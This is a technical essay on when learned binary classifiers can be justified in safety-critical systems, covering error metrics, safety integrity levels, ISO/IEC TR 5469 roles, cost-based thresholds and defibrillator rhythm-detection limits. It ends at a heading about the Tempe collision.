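# Learned binary classifiers in safety-critical systems: when is their use justified?

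## What is a learned binary classifier, and when is its job safety-critical?

A binary classifier sorts each input into one of two classes. It might sort camera images into "obstacle" and "clear track", X-rays into "tumour" and "no tumour", or traffic on a vehicle's internal network into "attack" and "normal". The positive class is the condition the classifier is meant to detect, which in safety work is usually dangerous, and the negative class is the absence of that condition. A learned classifier gets its behaviour from examples that people have already sorted, rather than from rules written by a programmer.

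### From examples to scores to labels

Developers usually train a classifier by supervised learning. They collect inputs and pair each one with its correct label. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's numerical parameters (millions or billions of them in a deep neural network) to reduce a loss function, which measures the model's errors on those examples. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a consensus study from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, points out that training rarely brings the loss to zero, and that even zero loss on the training data would guarantee nothing about the model's performance on new images.

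With supervised learning, nobody has to write down what a pedestrian looks like in pixels, but engineers then have no written requirement to check the finished component against. Conventional components come with a functional specification, whereas a learned component's specification is, according to the National Academies, a set of training examples.

Most classifiers produce a label in two steps, which Gharib, Zoppi and Bondavalli, in *On the Properness of Incorporating Binary Classification Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022), write as two nested functions. The model gives the input a number, the score, and a decision function then turns the score into "positive" or "negative", usually by comparing it with a threshold. The k-nearest-neighbour method is simple enough to follow by hand. Take k = 15. For a new case, the program finds the 15 training examples most similar to it and counts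 how many of them are positive. That count is the score. Under majority voting the threshold is 8, so a case with 9 positive neighbours gets a positive label and a case with 5 gets a negative one. If an engineer lowers the threshold to 4, the second case becomes positive too. The model has not changed at all, but the classifier now catches more dangers and raises more false alarms. (Whether anyone may read a score as a probability is a separate matter, called calibration.)

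### Four outcomes, and the metrics built on them

Every labelled case falls into one of four cells.

| | Classifier's label: positive | Classifier's label: negative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Danger present | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN), a miss |
| Danger absent | False positive (FP), a false alarm | True negative (TN) |

The common metrics are ratios of these counts, apart from the last, which comes from the scores:

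- Sensitivity, also called recall, is TP / (TP + FN), the share of positive cases that the classifier labels positive. The false-negative rate is one minus the sensitivity.
- Specificity is TN / (TN + FP), the share of negative cases that it labels negative.
- Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are real.
- Accuracy is (TP + TN) divided by all cases.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, or 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).
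- The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a randomly drawn positive case has a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one. (The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves.)

Prevalence, the share of cases that are positive in use, strongly affects some of these numbers and doesn't affect others. Suppose that one case in 1,000 is dangerous and that a classifier has a sensitivity and a specificity of 99% each. Out of a million cases, 1,000 are dangerous, and the classifier catches 990 of them and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless cases, which is 9,990. Of the 10,980 alarms in total, 990 are real, so the precision is about 9%.

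Accuracy can make a useless classifier look good. On the same million cases, a program that prints "negative" every time scores 99.9%, better than the classifier above, and misses every danger. Gharib and colleagues argue that these metrics were not developed with safety in mind. Accuracy counts correct predictions of both kinds, precision and F1 focus on true positives, and none of them isolates the misses, which precision leaves out entirely. The false-negative rate does isolate them, and it relates most directly to how safety engineers state their targets.

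### Safety-critical jobs

The arithmetic so far applies equally to a spam filter. The National Academies define a system as safety-critical when its failure or malfunction can physically harm people, the environment or property. Their examples include anti-lock brakes, ventilators and reactor shutdown systems. A classifier's job inside such a system is safety-critical when a wrong label can contribute to that harm.

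In functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with protective electronics, a hazard is a potential source of harm. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a set of lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, uses a washing machine as the example. The hazards are the water and the rotating drum, and the hazardous event is someone opening the door while the drum turns. A safety function prevents or limits such an event by bringing the equipment to a safe state, in which the hazard is absent or under control, such as when a train has stopped. Each time the function has to act is called a demand, and the probability of failure on demand is the chance that it does not act when it has to.

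For functions that rarely have to act, a short formula ties these terms together. It comes from an explanation by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level* reproduces:

hazard rate = demand rate × average probability of failure on demand

Lundteigen uses one demand a year and a failure probability of 0.005 per demand. The function may therefore fail once in 200 demands, so the hazardous event happens on average once in 200 years.

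The formula holds only if the protection is adequately independent of whatever creates the demand. A camera-based classifier can easily fail this condition. For example, fog that keeps a driver from seeing an obstacle creates the demand, and the same fog may hide the obstacle from the classifier. Its misses would then be concentrated in the cases where the driver needs it.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts tolerable failure probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The ranges below apply to the low-demand mode, in which the safety system is called on no more than about once a year. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) lists each range with its risk reduction, the reciprocal of the failure probability.

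| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | more than 10, up to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | more than 100, up to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | more than 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | more than 10,000, up to 100,000 |

These ranges come from the 2010 edition. IEC (2026) lists a third edition as in development, with voting due to close on 13 November 2026. According to Lundteigen, some industries rule out SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic to build and operate, while many railway signalling functions comply with it. When demands are more frequent, or the function runs continuously as flight controls do, the standard uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead, and SIL 4 covers rates from 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸.

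### Misses per danger

For a danger detector, a demand is one occurrence of the danger, and failing on demand means missing it. The classifier's contribution to the probability of failure on demand is therefore its false-negative rate, counted per dangerous event. In the base-rate example, the classifier missed 10 of 1,000 dangers. If each danger was a separate event, the classifier's probability of failure on demand is 10⁻², which belongs to SIL 1. Dividing the 10 misses by all one million predictions gives 10⁻⁵, which would wrongly suggest SIL 4. Adding another million images of empty track to the test would halve that figure without changing the probability of failure on demand.

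The same care applies when one danger produces many images. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyses an aircraft braking aid that uses a neural network to detect "No Entry" signs while the aircraft taxis. The safety assessment allows a missed sign in at most 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations. The network processes 12 images on the approach to a sign, and the system confirms a detection if the network detects the sign in at least 6 of them. If the network misses the sign in one image out of ten, independently each time, the chance of seven or more misses is about 5 in 100,000, so a sensitivity of 90% per image is enough to meet the requirement of 99.98% per sign.

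That result depends heavily on the assumption that misses are independent. But twelve consecutive pictures of one sign share the same light, angle and dirt on the lens. If the classifier missed either all twelve pictures or none, the miss rate per sign would be one in ten, about 2,000 times the calculated rate.

A false-negative rate also covers only one part of the safety function. The 61508 Association calculates the failure probability of a typical process-industry function, which closes valves when pressure rises too far. The pressure sensors contribute 0.00024, the logic 0.000002 and the valves 0.00105, for a total of about 0.0013, which is in the SIL 2 range. If a classifier that misses 1% of dangers replaced the sensors, the total would rise to about 0.011. The function would drop to SIL 1, and nearly all of its failure probability would come from the classifier.

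### How a fixed model can have a failure probability

The figures for sensors and valves describe random hardware failures, in which parts wear out or stick at unpredictable times. A learned classifier's failures are repeatable. Once training ends and its parameters are fixed, the same input always produces the same label, so rerunning it on the same image cannot correct a wrong label. Engineers call such failures systematic. They have traditionally left systematic failures out of the probability calculation and relied on a disciplined development process to guard against them. In civil aviation, Pai notes, numerical safety objectives apply only to hardware, and software must instead be developed to a prescribed level of rigour.

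It may then seem a category mistake to say that a fixed model fails with probability 0.01. Pai's answer is that the chance lies in the inputs. The world supplies them with some distribution, and the model is wrong on a definite subset of them. Writing f for the model and 1_f(x) for a marker that equals 1 when the model's label for input x is wrong and 0 when it is right, he defines

probability of failure = Σ 1_f(x) · Pr(x)

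with the sum running over all possible inputs. In words, it is the total probability of the inputs on which the model errs. For a danger detector the relevant sum runs over dangerous inputs only, weighted by how often each occurs among dangers, and the result is the false-negative rate.

Under this definition, a failure probability depends on both the model and the distribution of its inputs. For example, suppose a hypothetical sign detector misses every sign that has a low sun behind it, and no others. At an airport where 1% of encounters with signs happen against a low sun, its probability of failure on demand is 0.01. At an airport with west-facing taxiways and busy evenings, the share might be 10%, and the same detector would then have a probability of 0.1, which is outside the SIL table. A claim about failure probability therefore has no definite meaning unless it includes the conditions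 of use (the operational domain). Nobody knows the input distribution exactly. Developers estimate the failure probability from test data, and the estimate is only as good as the match between those data and the inputs in service.

The average error rate also doesn't show how unevenly the risk is spread. If the classifier misses a particular sign at sunset, a pilot who taxis past that sign every evening at sunset will face the same miss each time, even if the average miss rate over the whole airport is 1%. A valve that sticks at random would spread the risk evenly over the people who depend on it.

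### Benchmark accuracy and safety targets

The National Academies give 97.0%, from a 2019 paper, as the best accuracy achieved on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They describe an error rate of 10⁻⁹ as a common baseline for safety-critical systems with an algorithmic component. The 3% error rate on ImageNet is 30 million times higher. The National Academies conclude that existing machine-learning methods cannot close this gap alone, and that engineers have to design systems that meet the target even though the learned component does not.

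That conclusion is sound for the most demanding jobs, but the ratio is questionable. In IEC 61508, 10⁻⁹ is a number of dangerous failures per hour, at the far end of SIL 4, while the ImageNet figure is the share of photographs assigned to the right object category. Neither is a rate of misses per danger. The requirement also varies with the job. The National Academies themselves suggest SIL 1 for traffic lights and SIL 4 for fly-by-wire flight controls. A low-demand detector that missed only 3% of dangers would be within the SIL 1 range if the rest of the safety function added little to the failure probability, and Pai's sign detector is allowed to miss one image in ten because a pilot is also watching for the sign. Better benchmark scores since 2019 do not show that a classifier meets its requirement, because a score on somebody else's photographs is not a false-negative rate in the place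 of use.

Gharib and colleagues use the term "properness" for the question of whether a particular classifier should go into a particular system. When is anyone justified in relying on a learned classifier for a job, given the job's dangers, the rate of misses it can tolerate, and the evidence and safeguards available?

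## Does the task need a learned component, and what role may it have?

Because a learned classifier comes without a written specification, engineers should first ask whether something simpler could do the job.

Designers should also ask whether the task is necessary. Under IEC 61508, they should first remove the hazard through design, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on information for users. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an unchanged reprint of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, repeats this order and covers AI only in protective devices. A fence along a railway, for example, keeps most people off the track, so a detector would be needed less often.

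### The test of necessity

The system may still need a detector. If engineers can define the dangerous condition by something they can measure, and a conventional sensor with a fixed rule meets the target for missed dangers, there is no safety reason to use a learned component.

For excess pressure in a vessel, both answers are usually yes. The limit is a number that comes from the vessel's design, a sensor measures the pressure, and a single comparison decides whether to close the valves. A learned classifier that missed 1% of dangers would be about 40 times worse at this job than the pressure sensors in the 61508 Association's example. (The sensors' figure leaves out systematic failures, such as a sensor fitted in the wrong place, so it is somewhat flattering.)

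TR 5469 gives a general reason for the difference. When engineers know the scientific relationship between the quantities involved, they can build a transparent and sufficiently complete model and show that it meets the safety requirements. This is much harder to show when no such relationship is known.

Detecting a person on a railway track from a camera image is a case of the harder kind. The image is a grid of brightness values, and nobody has a formula that correctly determines from those values, in every case, whether a person is present. The National Academies raise the same problem when they ask how one would specify that an image contains a car. TR 5469 gives the example of a safety goal to detect every pedestrian on the road. The goal is easy to state, but the developer then has to define all the ways a pedestrian can appear, including in a wheelchair. A hand-written rule that looks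 for upright figures on two legs would miss a person in a wheelchair.

The result of the test can depend on how engineers describe the hazard. If a machine only has to stop when anything solid enters a marked zone, nobody has to define what counts as a person. TR 5469 cites two standards for protective sensors, IEC 61496 and IEC TS 62998-1, which break person detection down into traceable functions, such as requiring a certain number of pixels or measurement samples to return a value within a stated tolerance. At a level crossing, where the zone is small and fixed, a laser scanner or a radar might be enough. Detection from a moving train is harder because the zone is a strip of track hundreds of metres ahead, the track bends, and many solid objects stand right beside it.

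Redescribing the hazard can also reduce the learned part without removing it. TR 5469 describes a warehouse robot with cameras around its body. A neural network estimates the distance to each point in the images. Software then builds a three-dimensional view from these distances, checks whether anything violates the safety zone, and stops the motor if so. Only the distance estimate is learned, and engineers can validate everything else with existing standards.

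The complete function is still a binary classifier, and it may miss a person if the network overestimates their distance by a metre. Read strictly, the necessity test also requires a reason for using a network to estimate distances that a laser scanner can measure. There may be a good reason, for example that a scanner sweeping one horizontal plane can miss an overhanging load, but the robot example doesn't include one.

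Sometimes learning is useful during design but unnecessary in operation. Engineers can analyse a model's learned parameters, extract the underlying relationship and treat it as ordinary engineering knowledge. Suppose a model trained on the vibrations of failing bearings relies on the energy in one frequency band. The engineers can then program a limit for that band and leave the model out of the machine. TR 5469 accepts this approach, but notes that people often cannot understand the parameters of complex models such as neural networks.

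The test of necessity can rule out a learned component but cannot justify using one, because a task may be impossible with conventional sensors and also too demanding for any classifier we can build today.

### Four roles

If a classifier misses a danger, the effect depends on what else could prevent the harm. The table shows four roles that a learned classifier might have on a railway.

| Role | Example | What a miss does |
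| --- | --- | --- |
| Sole safety function | A driverless train brakes for people only if the classifier detects them | The train doesn't brake |
| Extra layer behind an existing barrier | A crossing has gates, and the classifier stops the train if someone is still between them | The gates protect people as well as they did before, but no better |
| Adviser to a human | The classifier sounds a warning and the driver decides whether to brake | The driver gets no warning, and may take the silence to mean that the track is clear |
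| Monitor of another component | The classifier checks whether fog has made the obstacle detector unreliable | The detector stays in use, which does harm if it then misses an obstacle |

A miss is most serious when the classifier is the sole safety function. It is less serious in the other roles, but only while certain conditions hold, and these can change.

An extra layer does no harm by missing a danger as long as the barrier in front of it stays as good as it was. But if the railway inspects the gates less often because the classifier is there, people depend on the classifier for protection that the gates used to provide, and nobody set its miss rate for that purpose.

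According to the National Academies, machine-learning tools now often advise practitioners in medical imaging and diagnosis, and the practitioner remains responsible for the patient's safety. The committee adds that this arrangement is generally inconsistent with the approach to safety-critical systems, where developers should assure compliance without human intervention and demonstrate it before deployment. TR 5469 warns that a human supervisor sometimes fails to reduce the risk enough, and can add to it. In its example, a driver who hasn't noticed black ice doesn't understand why the automated car is driving so carefully, and takes over. Developers need to measure how many misses a human or a second channel catches.

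As an example of the monitoring role, the National Academies describe a car that may drive itself only on freeways, in daytime and in good weather, with a second component that checks whether these conditions hold. Satellite navigation can determine whether the car is on a freeway, so that check needs no learned component. Judging light, fog and rain may require computer vision, and a learned monitor makes errors of its own. If it misses fog, the car keeps driving itself in conditions it was not designed for.

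### The classification in ISO/IEC TR 5469

TR 5469 classifies the role of AI along two axes. One of them, the usage level, describes what the AI does in relation to the safety function.

| Usage level | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| A1 | The AI is part of a safety-related system and can make automated decisions for its function |
| A2 | The AI is part of a safety-related system but cannot make such decisions, as in diagnostics |
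| B1 | Developers use the AI only during development, and the resulting function can make automated decisions |
| B2 | Developers use the AI only during development, and no automated decisions are possible |
| C | The AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often it has to act |
| D | The AI is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because of measures such as a software sandbox |

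The technology class describes how well existing methods can handle an AI component. In Class I, developers can build and review the component under existing functional safety standards. A simple linear function whose parameters an engineer set by hand would usually qualify. In Class II, those standards don't fully suffice, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. In Class III, the standards don't suffice and developers can't identify such requirements and methods. A single component may contain elements from several classes. For example, the C++ libraries a neural network runs on can be in Class I, while the trained network is more likely in Class II or III.

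| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1, A2, B1, B2, C | Existing risk-reduction concepts can apply | An appropriate set of requirements for that level | No adequate properties and methods known at publication |
| D | Existing risk-reduction concepts apply | Existing risk-reduction concepts apply | Existing risk-reduction concepts apply |

At levels A1 to C, all learning must take place during development. A model may keep learning while in use only at level D.

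The sole safety function in the railway example belongs to level A1. The extra layer fits level C, which includes AI that clearly reduces risk further and whose failure is not critical to keeping risk acceptable. Monitors resemble the diagnostics at A2, although TR 5469 notes that the evaluation can change when safety depends heavily on the diagnostic. Advisers have no level of their own, but TR 5469 assigns level C or D to tools that help a human supervisor foresee the outcome of a decision. A2 seems a better fit for a warning that the safety function relies on.

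TR 5469 works through two examples and classifies both as A1 and Class II. The first is the protective stop of the warehouse robot, which halts the motor without human approval. The second is a camera network in a car with a mission layer for planning and driving, and a protection layer that can trigger a protective stop or command the brakes.

To arrive at Class II, the analyst lists the properties that the network should have and looks for methods that address each one. One property for the car is specifiability. Developers specify a pedestrian's appearance in an image by specifying the data set. They state which road types and weather conditions the pictures must cover, and how people must label them. In a lane-marking example, two people annotate each picture independently and a third re-annotates a random 10%. For the robot, the analysis of verifiability includes performance measures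 for pixels, images, sequences and whole data sets, as well as stopping criteria that the developers fix in advance.

These are sensible precautions, but neither example includes a tolerable miss rate or a test result. Class II means that somebody has judged that suitable methods exist, whether or not a particular network has passed them. Two competent assessors could easily disagree about whether the known methods for, say, generalisation are good enough. This matters a lot because a network moved from Class II to Class III has no recognised route at levels A1 to C. The scheme also doesn't prescribe the "appropriate set of requirements", so developers have to work it out from existing safety concepts and the report's review of the literature.

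ISO and IEC are developing a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, in three parts. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 contains requirements that developers are meant to use with the functional safety standards for their field. The proposal for Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, describes guidance, and Part 3 will give examples.

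ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is descriptive, and the main change in the new text is that it will set requirements, which would give assessors something definite to check. BSI, the British standards body, lists no change of scope. The new text will cover all types of AI technology, with details on machine learning and some general considerations on how security threats affect safety. No part seems to be out yet. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. BSI's catalogue lists the 2024 report as current.

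### The restrictive position

Some engineers would keep learned components out of demanding safety functions, or allow them only behind conventional safeguards. Much of the reasoning comes from the National Academies, which object not only to the gap in error rates but also that current machine-learning components rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events, and cannot guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions. Training tends to favour common cases over the uncommon ones that safety functions often exist to handle. Formal proof does not scale to large networks, so developers have to rely on testing. The committee also wants manufacturers to demonstrate that a system is sufficiently safe before it comes into broad use, instead of leaving others to investigate after an accident.

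TR 5469 notes that some functional safety standards explicitly forbid AI. The software part of IEC 61508, in its 2010 edition, rates "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended at SIL 2, SIL 3 and SIL 4. This entry covers the use of AI to correct faults in a running system, not classifiers in general, and developers can still use a technique rated not recommended if they justify the choice. According to TR 5469, the entry is under review for future editions.

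The milder version of the position is to put conventional engineering around the learned component. TR 5469 favors an architecture that can tolerate a failure over one that depends only on better AI. One such design is the safety cage, in which a non-AI function calculates an acceptable range of outputs and keeps the learned component's output within it.

A safety cage suits a controller that might steer too sharply, but it is much less help with a danger detector. The detector's harmful output is "clear", and a guard can overrule that label only if it can detect that the track is not clear. A conventional guard that detects people well enough to do this could do the classifier's job itself, and one that doesn't won't catch the classifier's misses. TR 5469 similarly notes that simple limits on a controller can be so tight that the system merely mimics the limiter and the learned component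 adds nothing.

A conventional guard can still reduce the damage without recognising the danger. For example, it could cap a train's speed whenever a visibility sensor detects fog, so that the train can stop in a shorter distance. The restrictive position is therefore workable if a conventional sensor meets the target or the operator accepts such a limit. Otherwise, it means doing without the function.

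### The permissive position and its baseline

Leaving out a classifier also has risks, because the people it might protect are already exposed to the danger, and any accidents it would have prevented will still happen. The permissive position therefore compares the classifier with present practice.

Safety engineers already have a criterion of this kind, GAMAB (French for "globally at least as good"), which requires a new system to be at least as good overall as a comparable existing one. TR 5469 lists GAMAB among the general risk criteria that the argument for accepting an AI system should agree with. It also lists ALARP, which requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, and minimum endogenous mortality, which compares the added risk with a natural death rate, regardless of the existing system. An advocate of the permissive position could also use ALARP, since a developer who omits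 a practicable improvement may have to explain why.

TR 5469 also states that the required level of functional safety is the same with or without AI. This rules out both a stricter and a more lenient target for a learned component.

For the pressure function, both positions lead to the same decision, because a classifier that misses 1% of dangers is worse than an ordinary sensor. They lead to different decisions where the present protection is poor. Suppose that on a railway line a person is on the track ahead of a train ten times a year, and that drivers fail to notice two of the ten in time. Suppose also that a classifier that can apply the brakes by itself detects half of the people the drivers miss.

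A classifier that missed half of all dangers would be outside the SIL table as a sole safety function, and a restrictive assessor would rightly reject it. As an extra layer, it would cut accidents from two a year to one, so waiting five years for a better model would lead to five more accidents. But if drivers paid less attention once they had the classifier, and missed four people in ten instead of two, the line would be back to two accidents a year.

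The hardest part of this argument is usually establishing the baseline, which is the share of dangers that drivers miss. Accident records contain the two collisions, but not the occasions when a driver saw someone and braked. Two collisions a year mean that drivers miss 20% of dangers if there are ten a year, but only 2% if there are a hundred. Replacing the drivers with a classifier that misses 5% would cut the number of misses to a quarter in the first case and multiply it by two and a half in the second. Establishing the baseline therefore requires counting the dangers that ended well, perhaps from cab video. A simulator trial gives a known number of dangers, but drivers who know they are being tested are probably more alert than usual.

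The comparison must also test the classifier and the baseline on the same dangers, in the same light and weather, and count a detection only if it comes early enough for the train to stop. The baseline is the whole present arrangement, including fences and signals, not just the driver's eyesight. The classifier should also be compared with the best available conventional improvement, because even if it detects dangers better than a tired driver, it may improve safety less than a new fence would.

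Even if the average miss rate is measured correctly, it can fall while the risk to one group rises. Suppose the drivers really do miss 20% of people, and the classifier that replaces them misses 5% overall but nearly everyone in a wheelchair. The total number of accidents falls and the system may well satisfy GAMAB, yet wheelchair users are in much greater danger than before. If the railway keeps the drivers and adds the classifier, wheelchair users are no worse off as long as the drivers stay as attentive as they were. The permissive argument is therefore much stronger for adding a learned component than for replacing a person or a sensor with one.

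## Which error is worse, and by how much?

Lowering the decision threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, so engineers who choose a threshold have to decide how much worse one error is than the other.

### From two costs to a threshold

The standard method gives each of the four outcomes a cost and picks the label with the lower expected cost. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, worked out the two-class case. The costs don't have to be money, and Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness. In the simplest cost matrix, correct labels have a cost of zero.

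| | Danger present | Danger absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label positive | 0 | C_FP, the cost of a false alarm |
| Label negative | C_FN, the cost of a miss | 0 |

Let p be the probability that a particular case is dangerous. A negative label costs something only if the danger is real, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. A positive label has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. The positive label is at least as good when

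(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. A train should then brake for an object that is 99.8% likely to be a plastic bag, because the remaining 0.2% chance of a person is twice the threshold.

Elkan shows that multiplying every cost by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the decisions unchanged. If correct labels have zero cost, only the ratio of the two error costs matters. Engineers can therefore use the rule without assigning a monetary value to a life, as long as they can say how many needless emergency stops they would accept to avoid missing one person.

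Correct labels are rarely free, though. A train that brakes for a real person is late too. Elkan warns about this kind of slip with a well-known set of German loan data, whose cost matrix charges the bank for turning down a good customer but not for turning down a bad one, although its cash position is the same either way. With all four costs included, the threshold becomes

(C_FP − C_TN) / (C_FP − C_TN + C_FN − C_TP)

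Suppose an emergency stop does 1 unit of harm, whether or not anyone is on the track, and hitting a person does 1,000. The threshold for braking is then a 1/1,000 probability that someone is on the track, which is practically the same as the 1/1,001 it would be if correct stops did no harm. If the train is already so close that braking would prevent only half of collisions, the expected harm of a correct alarm rises to 501 (1 for the stop, plus half of 1,000), and the threshold doubles to 1/500. The harm to count against a miss is therefore only what an alarm would have prevented, which can be much less than the whole harm of the accident.

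### Prevalence and the operating point

Manufacturers often fix one setting for a whole product, which corresponds to one point on its ROC curve. If π is the prevalence, the expected cost per case at that point is

π × false-negative rate × C_FN + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate × C_FP

Points with equal cost lie on straight lines in the ROC diagram, with slope

(1 − π) × C_FP / (π × C_FN)

Expected loss is lowest at the operating point where the curve has this slope. Raising the false-alarm rate up to that point adds enough sensitivity to outweigh the extra false alarms, but raising it further does not.

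The table shows the weighted total of errors over a million cases for a hypothetical detector at each of three settings. A false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 1,000.

| Prevalence | 90% sensitivity, 0.1% false alarms | 99% sensitivity, 1% false alarms | 99.9% sensitivity, 10% false alarms | No detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 10,000,900 | 1,009,000 | 190,000 | 100,000,000 |
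| 1 in 1,000 | 100,999 | 19,990 | 100,900 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2,000 | 10,100 | 100,009 | 10,000 |

The best setting changes with prevalence, even though the cost ratio stays the same. When only one case in 100,000 is dangerous, the 99% setting is slightly worse than having no detector, because its false alarms do more total harm than the misses it prevents would. A test on one data set has one fixed prevalence, so it can't show this. Petty (2025), in *Two Quantitative Methods for Measuring and Comparing the Performance of Binary Classifiers*, therefore recommends cost curves, which plot a classifier's expected cost over the whole range of conditions it might meet.

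The probability threshold stays at about 0.001 in every row, because the prevalence is already part of p. This causes trouble when developers train a model on a different mix of cases. Elkan proves that if the prevalence changes from b to b′ and nothing else does, the odds of danger (p divided by 1 − p) change by a fixed factor:

new odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] ÷ [b / (1 − b)]

Suppose the training set was half dangerous, and in service one case in 1,000 is. A score of 0.5 then corresponds to a real probability of 0.001, so the right cut-off on the raw score is about 0.5. An engineer who applied 0.001 to the raw scores would make the train brake for risks of one in a million. (All of this assumes that the scores were sound probabilities to begin with, which is the question of calibration.)

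### Defibrillators and the stricter limit on false alarms

Developers of safety-critical classifiers commonly assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm. In *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems*, Phan, Paoletti and colleagues (2018) train networks to predict whether a machine will reach an unsafe state within a set time. They write that a low false-negative rate is typically more important in safety-critical applications, and adjust the classification threshold to favour false alarms. This is reasonable for a monitor whose alarm only triggers a closer look.

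But the harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does next. Petty's main example is a classifier that recognises military targets, where a false positive means mistaking something else for a target. Petty's illustrative weights are 0.90 for a false positive, rated catastrophic, and 0.09 for a miss, rated critical. Under the simple rule, those weights give a threshold of about 0.91, so the system would label something a target only if that were very likely.

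The automated external defibrillator is a civilian case with published limits. A bystander attaches its pads to someone who has collapsed, and an algorithm decides from the heart's electrical signal whether to advise a shock. The shockable rhythms are ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers without pumping, and rapid ventricular tachycardia. Shocking any other rhythm does not help and may make the rhythm worse, according to *Fully Convolutional Deep Neural Networks with Optimized Hyperparameters*.

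In 1997 the American Heart Association set a separate performance goal for each kind of heart rhythm. The table compares those goals with results from two later studies. *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system* (Didon, Jekova and colleagues, 2024) analysed recordings from 285 patients treated by the Paris Fire Brigade. *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal* (Lim, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) tested a neural network that removes interference caused by chest compressions from the signal before a conventional algorithm approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reads it.

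| Rhythm | Correct advice | 1997 goal | Didon and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ventricular fibrillation | Shock | over 90% | 94.9% | 97.5% |
| Rapid ventricular tachycardia | Shock | over 75% | no figure | 94.6% |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | over 99% | 100% (16 of 16) | 99.3% |
| Asystole (no electrical activity) | No shock | over 95% | 99.7% | 98.0% |
| Other non-shockable rhythms | No shock | over 95% | 99.3% | 97.2% |

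A device may therefore miss almost one fibrillation in ten, but may wrongly advise a shock for fewer than one normal rhythm in a hundred. These goals are still in use. *ECG Analysis Algorithm Accuracy*, from a defibrillator's manual, lists the same limits and states that the device meets both the Association's recommendations and the US standard ANSI/AAMI DF80. The international device standard is IEC 60601-2-4. Its third edition (IEC, 2010) was later amended, and the amended text (IEC, 2018) has a separate clause on rhythm detectors. The European version, *EN 60601-2-4:2011* (CENELEC, 2011), has been listed as "confirmed" since 5 October 2026. Krauthamer, Gomatam and Tovar (2010), in *Performance Aspects of Automated Rhythm Detection Capabilities for AEDs*, write that national and international standards also use the Association's recommendations.

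A limit on an error rate doesn't measure how bad the error is, because several considerations go into setting it. It therefore doesn't follow that a wrong shock is ten times worse than a missed fibrillation. Krauthamer and colleagues, who worked at the FDA, explain the different limits for each rhythm by the risk and benefit of shocking it. A shock can disrupt a normal heartbeat that was keeping the person alive.

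How often a defibrillator's shock advice is correct also depends on how common shockable rhythms are among the people it is used on. Krauthamer and colleagues calculate that a device with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity gives correct shock advice 96.4% of the time among adults in hospital with apparent cardiac arrest, of whom 23% have a shockable rhythm. If bystanders attached the same device to people who had merely fainted, and one in 1,000 had a shockable rhythm, about 8% of its shock advice would be correct.

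A device that misses a fibrillation can also detect it at the next analysis. In the Paris protocol, rescuers continue chest compressions after a "no shock" decision, and the device analyses the rhythm again within two minutes. Lim and colleagues cite a fall in survival of 3–4% for each minute of delay with continuous compressions, and of 10–12% without them. A single miss that the next analysis corrects might therefore reduce the chance of survival by 6–8%, which is a serious harm but much smaller than certain death.

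That estimate fails if the device keeps making the same mistake. *Automated external defibrillator*, which covers cardiac arrests in children outside hospital, reports that the device missed 9 of 85 shockable rhythms and misclassified 3 of 1,515 non-shockable ones. The nine misses came from seven patients, so the device missed a shockable rhythm more than once in at least one child.

The Paris device also shows that the acceptable false-alarm rate depends on the action the alarm triggers. A first analysis, run during compressions, decides only whether to pause them. It wrongly called for a pause 118 times in 2,011 analyses, and the median interruption was 10 seconds. A second analysis, run on the clean signal, decides whether to shock. Of the 117 false alarms in which the rhythm was clearly non-shockable throughout, three still led to a shock after the second analysis. A false-alarm rate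 of several percent is tolerable when each false alarm interrupts compressions for about ten seconds, but would be unacceptable if each one delivered a shock.

For learned components, the limit on false alarms may well be the harder one to meet. The network from Lim and colleagues exceeds the fibrillation goal by more than seven percentage points, but the goal for normal rhythm by only 0.3. An earlier network they cite, which classifies the rhythm directly during compressions, reached 95.2% sensitivity for fibrillation but only 86.0% specificity. Lim and colleagues tested their network on clean heart signals with recorded compression noise added at a single fixed strength, so the 0.3-point margin might disappear with stronger noise.

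### Unneeded braking and the Tempe collision

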